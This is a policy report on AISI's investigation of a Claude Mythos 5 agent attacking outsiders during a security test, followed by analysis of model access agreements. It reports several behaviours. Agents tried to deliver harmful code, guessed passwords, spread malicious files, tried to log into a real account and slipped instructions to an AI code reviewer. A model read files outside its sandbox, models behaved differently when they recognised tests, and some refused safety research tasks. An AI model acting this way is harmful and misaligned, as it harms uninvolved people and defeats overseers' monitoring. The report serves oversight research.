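The worst run could have been an outlier, so AISI built a broader test. An automated process wrote 100 scenarios in which a model faces a security exercise with a stated target and notes from earlier failed attempts. AISI used a five-stage scale to measure how far the model went towards attacking an uninvolved outsider, with the last stage being an attempt to deliver harmful code. It tested eight models, all with the developers' hacking filters off.

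| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason given for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
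| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters for interpreting some of the low scores. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver harmful code, but when it gave up it mostly wrote that the attack would not work, while Opus 5 mostly wrote that the attack was wrong or not allowed. A more capable version of GPT-5.5 might get past the obstacles, and the rate rose across OpenAI's series from 0% to 7% to 32%. Opus 4.8's 8% may also be too low, since it ran out of space for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

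GPT-6 Astra's figure is harder to interpret because the model may have behaved worse than it would in a real exercise, thinking nothing was at stake. In 89% of its runs, it correctly wrote that the results of its commands were fabricated. AISI replies that the attacks still went beyond what the instructions allowed. It also recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation, partly because models sometimes say so in real use. OpenAI had found such statements in 0.76% of its internal traffic.

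AISI had already used this test, which it developed from the incident on its own network, on another company's model before the model's public release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published on 28 September, exactly two months after the alert, describes the tests.

An institute may be better placed than any developer to compare models across companies. AISI had the full reasoning of both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, with the filters off, and developers normally keep that reasoning from their competitors. Its choice of tools was less independent. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic product, played the outside world in all the simulations and classified all the results, and was also one of the models tested. Nothing suggests that this skewed the figures, which are not flattering to Anthropic, but a blind spot common to Claude models could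 have gone unnoticed.

### Anthropic's analysis of the same transcripts

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day, covers the main transcript and the eight other Mythos 5 runs that went beyond the limits of the test, whereas AISI concentrated on the worst run. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic found that the model had repeatedly guessed at the test computer's password in six of those eight. In five, it had expected an AI to review its code and tried to slip instructions to the reviewer. It had also tried to spread malicious files and to log in to a real developer's account. Some of the behaviour in the worst run therefore also occurred in other runs.

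Anthropic judged the case about as serious as its own earlier Mythos 5 incident, but thought the AISI agent had strayed somewhat less far from its task because it had tried permitted methods first. According to XenoSpectrum's summary of another finding, recognising the harm early reduced attacks, but an attack almost never stopped once it had begun. That is consistent with AISI's edited notes, which started after the agent had chosen its victim.

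AISI and Anthropic both concluded that Mythos 5 behaved worst of the models compared and that newer models did the same things far less often. Their agreement supports these conclusions, but less strongly than if they had worked independently, because they studied the same transcripts and discussed their findings as they went. Anthropic had also published its diagnosis of biased reasoning in September, so AISI already knew the leading hypothesis when it started.

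AISI could not check the likely origin of the model's behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish the task, whether or not the evidence supported them. They call their support for this indirect because they had no detailed information about training, and they recommend that researchers who have it investigate further. AISI lacked records that might have settled the question, but Anthropic has those records and had not settled it either.

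### Better behaviour or better recognition of a test

Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the newer models' improvement. AISI says it cannot tell, because the newer Anthropic models are also much more likely to recognise when their behaviour is being tested.

Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of its runs. When AISI asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it answered correctly 45% of the time. The newer Anthropic models did both much more often. If a model holds back because it thinks someone is checking its conduct, a low score does not show how it would behave when it thinks it is unobserved. AISI's reading of individual transcripts suggests that such suspicion explains at least some of Opus 5.5's clean record.

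Anthropic's internal figures show the same trend. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, collects them from the company's documentation. Anthropic measures the share of transcripts in which readings of a model's internal state link its recognition of a test to something it chose to do. That share was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. The figure needed here is how much this recognition changes the model's behaviour, and in which direction, and cheema complains that the company offers little or no estimate of it.

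Some of the improvement is probably real. Between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, the rate of severe harm fell by more than half in Anthropic's September simulations and almost to nothing in AISI's scenarios. The two tests measure different things, and Anthropic's pushed the models harder, but such a wide difference suggests that the size of the improvement depends a good deal on the test. To separate real improvement from the effect of the model recognising a test, an investigator would need scenarios that the model cannot recognise, or a way to suppress the recognition inside the model and run it again. For a closed model, the second method requires access that AISI did not report having.

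### The pause and the changes

After the incident, AISI stopped its riskiest security tests. On 1 October, about nine weeks after the alert, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume. Several AISI teams had worked on the changes, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's computer-security agency.

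AISI said in October that it had made the three changes it promised in August to make before restarting the riskiest tests. It tightened controls on the agents' internet access, and Anthropic confirms that such access is no longer standard in AISI's security tests. It added live monitoring that can flag or block an action during a test. It also reviewed how it designs its tests, including whether a model can solve each task by the intended route. AISI calls these changes a first phase.

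The first two changes would probably have shortened the July incident by days, but they also make the tests less realistic. AISI had opened the internet connection to learn what a model could do with an attacker's resources, and a closed or simulated network gives the model more reasons to suspect a test. The share of runs in which a model wrote that its results were fabricated rose from under 10% for GPT-5.5 to 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 89% for GPT-6 Astra. AISI says it is working on more realistic simulations. Until those simulations improve, AISI can test the newest models more safely than before, but with less confidence in what the results mean.

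### How far the case carries over

AISI had advantages in July that it would not have in most incidents. The agents ran on its own machines, so it could stop them, preserve the records and read every command without asking anyone. It knew what instructions the agents had received, and it could confirm which safeguards were off because it had arranged for them to be off. AISI relied on these advantages to contain the incident in an hour and publish a first report in a week.

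The next eleven weeks depended much more on the developers. To replay the incident, AISI needed a working copy of Mythos 5 with its filters off and its full reasoning visible, which an ordinary customer could not have bought. iTnews reported in August that Anthropic offered the model only through an invitation programme. If Anthropic had locked the model away, as OpenAI did with its own, AISI could not have replayed the incident.

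Anthropic cooperated, and had good reasons to. The incident was already public, the company was investigating similar behaviour in its own tests, and AISI's transcripts were useful to it. A developer that disputed the facts or was about to release the model might have cooperated less. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill.

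If the same agent had attacked the same maintainer from a customer's computer, AISI would have had only the maintainer's account, some public messages and perhaps a complaint from GitHub. It would not have had the agent's notes to edit, and it would have struggled to show that the model grew more confident as the evidence turned against it. It could still have built the 100 scenarios from a decent public description of the attack and run them on any model it could access. That would have shown which models were prone to carrying out such attacks, but AISI would have had to guess why this attack happened.

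A later incident could be harder to diagnose, even on AISI's own machines, because the October work relied heavily on what the models wrote down. On 2 December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported, based on the institute's pre-release testing, that several properties that let an overseer follow a model's conduct were weakening. If a model's written reasoning stops being a useful guide to its actions, an institute with every transcript will know what the model did but have much less evidence of why.

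## What the access agreements give the institutes

AISI could replay its July incident because Anthropic and OpenAI let it run their models with the filters off and the full reasoning visible. No published agreement required this. The UK government's published memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are short, voluntary and vague about access. The US centre has announced agreements with five developers but has only summarised them, and the White House finished a testing framework in August 2026 without publishing it. The institutes have often received more access than the public documents mention, but a developer could give them less without breaking any published promise.

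### The UK memoranda

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), AISI's parent ministry, agreed memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. All three deal mainly with public services, science, infrastructure and similar subjects, and give AI security a paragraph or two.

Only Google DeepMind's memorandum has a term about access to models. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company agrees to provide AISI with "priority technical access to its frontier models" and to exchange technical information about emerging security risks. The memorandum does not define priority technical access, which might mean an early account on the ordinary interface or something much closer to the model's internals. The arrangement lasts 36 months, until about the end of 2028.

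The other two agreements are looser. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) lists a new programme for sharing technical information among the things the partnership "may include". In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agree to continue the company's research collaboration with AISI. Both documents mention an existing partnership with AISI, so the working terms are probably in papers the government has not published. The arrangement for reading unredacted transcripts in the October investigation must have come from such papers or from a new negotiation after the incident.

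Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announced a separate research memorandum in December 2025, and each described it without reproducing it. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* mentions shared access to data and ideas, joint publications, and work on monitoring chains of thought. The company's own account, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), also lists proprietary models among the things to be shared. Isaac and Larter write that the company has worked with AISI to test its most capable models since the institute opened in November 2023.

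None of the three DSIT memoranda is legally binding. They also show that the ministry wants other things from the companies. It hopes OpenAI will help with infrastructure, and Google DeepMind is to work on a version of Gemini for England's schools. Under the Google memorandum, taking part neither helps nor harms the company's bids for government work. That deals with favouritism in procurement, but a ministry that wants a company's help may still be slow to press it for records the company would rather not share.

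Other countries' agreements give their institutes less. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025) announced a memorandum with Anthropic that covers exchanging information about how companies evaluate their models.

### The US agreements

The US institute announced its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive access to major new models before and after their public release, study their capabilities and safety risks, and send the companies suggestions in collaboration with its British counterpart. NIST summarised the two memoranda but did not include their texts.

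On 5 May 2026, the centre, by then called CAISI, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* described these as building on earlier partnerships, which the centre had renegotiated to fit the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST did not name the earlier partnerships, but it probably meant the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Outsiders cannot compare the old and new terms without the texts.

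The 2024 announcement focused on safety, while the 2026 announcement focused on national security and international competition. An agent that deceives the maintainer of an open-source project is clearly a safety problem, but a developer could argue that it is not a national security matter. The 2026 agreements also cover assessment after release and "other research", terms broad enough to include such a case if the developer wants to cooperate.

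The 2026 announcement is a more useful record of practice. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers frequently supplied models with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. A classified test may require the model to run on approved machines cut off from the public internet, which would bring the weights closer to government control than anything in the UK memoranda does. This is a guess, because NIST has not explained the arrangement and the developer might control those machines.

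Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* that Meta was the last major US developer without such an agreement in June 2026. Hale (2026) reported the same day in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House was urging Meta to sign one.

### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order that created another way for the US government to access frontier models, mostly without involving the US centre (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides which models qualify.

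The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it early to other "trusted partners", which the government and the developer choose together. NIST, the centre's parent agency, has only a consulting role. The order also rules out using these provisions to create any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

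The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was finished. The framework was not classified, but the White House would not release it, and the benchmarks and thresholds were classified (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. A White House official did not immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Meta and Nvidia joined the other large companies at a White House meeting the next day (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

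The order is therefore the best guide to the framework, and it concerns models' hacking ability before release. A model with mediocre hacking ability can still lie to its users or delete its logs, and nothing in the order would bring it to the government's attention. The framework may go further than the order, though not as far as public incident reporting, according to Axios.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA both set the threshold and judge which models cross it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. These changes would make the classification of models more credible, but they would not help an investigator after an incident, because they concern the decision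 about which models to test.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan centred on independent audits and the companies' own internal controls. Good audits might leave better records for an institute to request after an incident, but the companies would still be free to refuse those requests.

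### A ladder of access

"Access" can mean very different things. In early 2024 most outside auditors could only send a model questions and read its answers, which researchers call black-box access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that this can mislead auditors and gives them little help in fixing the problems they find. For example, an auditor who sees a refusal may not be able to tell whether it came from the model or from a filter around it. They recommended access to the model's inner workings and to the developer's training methods, data and internal test results.

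In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The result suggests that deeper access helps investigators, but four teams are too few to settle much. The training data was also unusually helpful because the researchers had planted the aim through training.

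The table below runs roughly from the easiest access to get to the hardest. "Closed" means that the developer keeps the weights.

| Access | What an investigator can learn with it | Known cases involving a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Whether customers can still trigger the behaviour, and how often | Any institute can buy this |
| A version before release | Whether the next model has the same fault | AISI with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra; the US centre with several unreleased models |
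| Safeguards switched off | Whether the fault is in the model or in the filters around it | AISI with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models; the US centre "frequently", according to NIST |
| Full chain of thought | What reasons the model wrote before it acted | AISI with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in 2026 |
| The right to retrain the model | Whether it hides abilities, and how easily training removes the behaviour | None announced |
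| Activations | Whether the model represented something it did not write | None announced |
| Weights | Everything above except training history, without asking the developer each time | None announced; the US centre has tested Chinese models that anyone can download |
| Training records | Where the behaviour came from | None announced |

Either institute may have unannounced private arrangements, since neither publishes all its terms. AISI is less likely to have one covering training records, because it reported that its researchers in the October investigation had no detailed information about how Mythos 5 was trained.

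*Investigating models for misalignment* describes how the UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 and two models already on sale. Researchers had the models work as coding assistants inside a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage research meant to make future AI safer. They found no sabotage, but the snapshot and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused certain safety research tasks, sometimes because the tasks involved their own training. A developer can act on such a finding before customers use the model, but testing an early copy gives an investigator little information about an incident that involved a different version.

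Access agreements can let the institutes test models with their safeguards off. According to NIST (2025), the US and UK institutes looked for security weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in 2025, and both companies described improvements they made as a result. Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, writes of "developer-provided deep system access" in this work. Removing the filters is probably the easiest concession for a developer to make, since the developer can restore them at any time and the institute never holds the model.

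Access to the model's full chain of thought was the most useful kind of access in 2026, especially when AISI could also edit the agent's notes and run it again. AISI reached much the same diagnosis as Anthropic without reading any activations, so at least for these incidents, full transcripts mattered more than access to the model's inner workings. AISI's December warning suggests that transcripts may not remain this useful.

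**Retraining.** Some faults do not show up however the investigator phrases the question. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues, many of them at AISI, built models that deliberately underperformed in tests and challenged a second team to identify them, which it could not do reliably. But training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored the hidden ability. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had deliberately underperformed. An investigator could use retraining in a similar way to test whether a model could follow an instruction it had claimed it could not.

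**Activations and weights.** Developers have a serious reason to refuse access to a model's internals, because a thief who copies the weights has the whole product without its safeguards. To reduce the risk, Casper and colleagues suggested letting auditors work on the developer's premises, or giving them an interface that returns internal measurements without revealing the weights. The US centre is researching related techniques with the nonprofit OpenMined, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. OpenMined's software lets organisations compute on each other's data without handing it over. In an investigation, it could search a developer's logs and return only the matches, although the institute would still have to trust that the logs were complete.

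**Training records.** These are at the bottom of the table because they are commercially sensitive. An institute can use them without the weights, and a developer could send a description of a training task immediately, but doing so would show outsiders how the developer makes its models better than its competitors' models.

### Using the agreements in an incident

If a model already on sale starts damaging customers' files and an institute wants to find out why, the US agreements fit the case best, since both NIST announcements mention access or assessment after release. The UK's memorandum with Google covers "frontier models" without mentioning release, so it probably includes models on sale. The June framework, as far as the order describes it, ends when the model reaches its first trusted partners. Access to a model on sale may cover only the current version. The UK memoranda do not require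 anyone to keep old versions, and NIST's summaries do not mention such a requirement.

Access to internal models is less certain. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The 2024 agreements concern major new models before and after "their public release", which a company could read as excluding a model with no release date. The US centre has tested unreleased models, but NIST did not explain whether those were internal tools or products awaiting launch. Under the June order, a developer may ask the government to assess a model under development, but the 30 days of access are tied to a planned release, so they may never begin if the company doesn't plan one. The Google memorandum is worded loosely enough to include internal models if Google agrees.

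The largest gap is logs of real use, which show what customers asked for and what the agent did. These logs contain a lot of personal data. Under the Google memorandum, the two sides cannot process personal data between them without a separate data-sharing agreement. Unless one already exists, lawyers would have to negotiate it during the emergency. The Anthropic memorandum mentions usage data only in connection with the company's Economic Index, a study of how people use AI at work and elsewhere, which would be less useful to an investigator than to an economist. When AISI needed examples of real use for its Opus 4.5 study, it took them from its own staff's use of Anthropic's coding tool. This suggests, but does not prove, that the institute had no customer logs to use.

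None of the UK memoranda sets a deadline for providing anything, names an emergency contact or requires a company to tell AISI about an incident. NIST wrote in May 2026 that the centre's agreements were flexible enough to allow a rapid response to "continued AI advancements", which sounds more like a reference to new models than to emergencies. The 30 days in the June order limit how long the government can have a model before release, not how long a company can take to answer a request.

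An institute could start work within hours if its existing accounts kept working. AISI's July accounts for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, would have let it begin testing either model after an incident elsewhere, unless the developer had withdrawn that model. AISI would have to ask the developer for its transcripts, or for access to an internal model the institute had never used. The EU AI Office can make legally binding requests of this kind, whereas AISI and the US centre need the company's agreement.

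## What happens when a developer withholds access

On 1 September 2026, four weeks after AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had attacked people outside its test, Anthropic released its successor, Mythos 5.1, without letting AISI test it first. Anthropic had published no promise to allow testing before release. AISI was running the model by late October. By then, the US government had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from the institute, so AISI's access depended on Washington as well as on the companies.

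### The Mythos 5.1 refusal

The Financial Times broke the news about a week after the launch. It reported that comparable US organisations had received the model and that British officials feared American AI companies were turning protectionist, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no public reason and did not answer questions for ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Cabinet Office told ITPro that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release just a week earlier.

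US policy is the most likely reason. In June, the US government had cut off foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, the version of the same model sold to the public with stricter filters. That month it also asked OpenAI to restrict a release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). In July, CNBC's sources said that new partners for both companies' restricted models needed government approval, though the White House called the arrangement voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

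*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) describes a Politico report that, by September, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, it wrote that the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

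This explanation does not account for two other models. Ticong (2026) noted in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Mythos 5 had also been restricted to selected US organisations, yet AISI still tested it. AISI also received GPT-6 Astra early, although the US official described the policy as covering every new frontier model. US testers may have finished with Astra in time for AISI to follow, or officials may have applied the policy unevenly. Neither government has published the dates needed to tell which.

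There is little evidence that Anthropic was punishing AISI for its August report, though the timing also raises that possibility. AISI had criticised an OpenAI model in the same report and still received OpenAI's next one, and Anthropic kept sharing Mythos 5 transcripts and published its own assessment alongside AISI's in October. A disagreement over precautions is more plausible. Anthropic had paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models after the July incidents and resumed them only under new conditions. AISI had promised tighter controls in August but did not report them in place until October. That might explain a delay to the hacking tests, but AISI has other teams that could still have tested the model.

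The Next Web suggested waiting for Anthropic's next launch to see whether Mythos 5.1 was an exception. That launch came on 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI was set to miss these too. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed its request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration.

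AISI's October investigation covered both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, so the institute had them by 23 October at the latest. It waited up to seven weeks for Mythos 5.1. A routine safety test is still useful after such a delay, though less useful, but an investigation of an agent that is still running can't wait that long, because by then the developer may have updated the model and the agent may have done much more damage.

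### Disputes in 2024 and 2025

The Financial Times described Mythos 5.1 as the first major model that a developer had withheld from the British institute before launch, though the institute's history suggests otherwise. In June 2023, Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. At Bletchley Park that November, leading developers backed a non-binding plan for governments to help test models before and after release. Neither pledge set a deadline or specified what kind of access the companies would give.

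By February 2024 the companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a problem. In April, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the institute early access, and that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that pre-release testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Two months later, Anthropic let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch. MLex's *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute* called such sharing rare.

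At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers committed to assess a frontier model's risks before deploying it and to explain how outsiders, including governments, took part in the assessment. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, calling the release experimental, and published a short report in April. That August, about 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its commitments, and Time reported that AISI had received the model only after its release.

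Google replied that it was honouring the Seoul commitments and that AISI was among the outside testers of Gemini 2.5. The commitments did not require the company to give any government the model first, so AISI's late access was not in itself a breach. The late safety report was harder to defend because, regardless of what Google called the release, it had opened the model to free Gemini app users within days.

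In these disputes, the companies objected over time, procedure and definitions, which AISI could hope to resolve by talking to them. The obstacle in September 2026 was probably a request from another government, which AISI could not have removed by improving its relationship with Anthropic.

### Why access is weakest after an incident

Before a release, an institute can offer a developer free expert testing and a list of faults to fix in private. After an incident, the developer has less reason to grant access, because it already knows that something is wrong and an outside investigation could show more people how serious the problem is.

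An outside finding hurt Anthropic in June. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in the company, found a possible way round Fable 5's filters and told Anthropic about it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then talked to US officials, and the government issued the directive that froze Anthropic's best models, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Anthropic flew a senior technical team to Washington over a weekend. ITPro reported that the company thought the flaw might be narrow. Anthropic still suspended the models for all users, and the controls on Fable 5 lasted into July. An official finding that a model knowingly attacks strangers could easily do a company more harm than that.

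Lawsuits also give a developer reason to be cautious about sharing transcripts. Anyone harmed by an agent would want the transcripts that show what information it had, and the developer's lawyers would want as few outsiders as possible to hold copies. AISI belongs to a ministry subject to freedom-of-information law. The law has exemptions for commercial secrets, but the developer does not have the final say on whether they apply.

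Developers sometimes restrict access for safety reasons. After the July incidents, Anthropic began asking outside hacking testers to run unreleased models in a sealed environment, with no internet connection by default. Testers must also check beforehand that each exercise is solvable, state the limits in the prompt, and monitor the model's reasoning and actions live. These demands are reasonable, but a developer that suspends outside access after an incident, as Anthropic briefly did, removes it just when an investigator needs it.

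The conditions also suit running a new test better than replaying an old incident. To replay one, an investigator may need to give the model the same faulty instructions it originally received, such as a false statement that it has no internet access. Anthropic tells testers to avoid such statements, so the investigator would have to negotiate an exception, even with a simulated internet that removes most of the danger.

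National restrictions could tighten for the same reason. If an incident alarms US officials, they may limit who can use the model, and a British investigator could lose access because of the incident under investigation. British officials already feared that only Washington would review frontier AI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called the Mythos 5.1 refusal "just the start of what is to come", because the US increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The October reversal counts against his prediction, but the US changed its policy within three weeks and could change it again.

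Release schedules leave little time for outside testing. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 three weeks after Mythos 5.1. If US agencies have to finish their tests first, other testers may have no time before the launch, and asking them to wait then amounts to refusing them access. During an incident, the engineers who could answer an investigator's questions are likely to be busy repairing the model or preparing the next one.

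An institute needs the same few companies to hand over their next models, so it has a reason to be tactful about the current ones. AISI does not seem to have softened its findings in August, when it named both models and described the worst attack in detail. But it then missed Anthropic's next release. Even if the two events were unrelated, staff at smaller institutes may conclude that frank reports put their access at risk. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued after the refusal that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

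### The case for voluntary access

Despite these weaknesses, AISI has probably had deeper access through goodwill than any government has yet obtained through law. According to Ticong, Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received models at several stages of development, versions unavailable to the public, early safeguards, and internal security information. The researchers used these to look for ways round the protections, and Anthropic changed its defences in response. In April 2026, within days of Anthropic announcing Mythos Preview, AISI found that it was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

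The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did much worse. According to The Next Web, it began testing Mythos 5 in September 2026 after months of talks, when Mythos 5.1 was already out, and it did not get the newer model. But ENISA does not enforce the EU's AI Act and had to negotiate for the model, so its experience shows only that some voluntary arrangements are much slower than others.

The June freeze is better evidence about compulsion, and it supports the opposite conclusion, because legal pressure won access. To get the controls lifted, Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the US government more early access, ITPro reported. But the freeze also cut off every user of a product for weeks, and Britain could hardly use the same tool against an American company.

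Developers also benefit from giving outsiders access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a low-severity incident in which an outside partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw the model exploit a flaw in its closed environment to read files it should not have reached. After AISI published its findings in August, an OpenAI spokesperson called independent testing "essential" (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*). Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, considers AISI more capable overall than its US counterpart. If he is right, a company that relies only on the US centre gets a weaker check on its work.

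How far this argument applies to incidents depends on what the developer already knows. A company that cannot explain its model's behaviour, as Anthropic could not in August, has good reason to want help. But once a company has found the cause and dislikes it, it gains almost nothing from an outside investigation, even though the public would need one most in that case.

### Working without the developer

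The easiest option for an institute that is refused access is to buy the public version. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have identical weights and differ in their filters, so AISI, which was refused Mythos 5.1, could have started testing the same model the day Fable 5.1 went on sale. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's filters still block some harmless requests about security and are more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

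Independent testers had already run into this problem with Fable 5. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, it refused some of their prompts and passed others to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the substitution rate reached 100%. An investigator who didn't notice the switch would be diagnosing the wrong model. The filters should matter less if the incident involved an agent that lied to a customer or deleted files, since those tasks look like ordinary work, but the investigator would still see the product only as customers do.

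People outside the company also hold evidence. After its July incident, AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had dealt with, Axios reported. Platforms like GitHub keep their own records of accounts, messages and submitted code, which the developer cannot edit. A customer whose agent misbehaved has the instructions it received and often a record of much of what it did. An institute could collect this evidence and turn it into test scenarios for the public model. The tests would show how readily the model repeats the behaviour, but little about the cause. This approach works only if victims notice the attack, and two of the organisations that Claude broke into had not.

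Institutes can also study similar behaviour in models that anyone can download, where no company can refuse them access. This helps them develop methods and learn which kinds of training produce a fault, but it is weak evidence about a particular closed model, because nobody outside the company has seen how that model was trained.

Finally, an institute or its government can make a refusal public. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access to Anthropic's model, and a British official confirmed to the press that the White House had made the request. Washington dropped the request less than three weeks after Politico revealed it. The administration has not explained why, so the publicity may have had little effect.

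## Legal powers to demand access

When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the UK's AISI test it, AISI could ask for access but had no legal power to require it. The EU AI Office has been able to demand documents and models from developers since 2 August 2026, and the European Commission, which it belongs to, can fine those that refuse. By early December the Commission had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their summer incidents, but nobody had reported it demanding a model. Neither the UK nor the US has given its institute comparable powers.

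### What the EU AI Act allows

The EU AI Act applies to providers, the companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026). The AI Office has opened a secure channel through which people working with providers can report violations, so it may learn of incidents that a provider has not disclosed.

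*Article 91* (European Commission) lets the Commission demand the records that the Act already requires a provider to keep, and anything else it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. Each request must state its purpose, the information wanted, a deadline and the possible fines. This power probably covers full transcripts, server logs and descriptions of training tasks, none of which the published voluntary agreements promise. But the Commission has to connect its questions to a legal duty. It can ask why a model attacked a stranger, because the provider had to assess and reduce that risk. It would find it harder to justify a long inquiry into behaviour that was merely odd.

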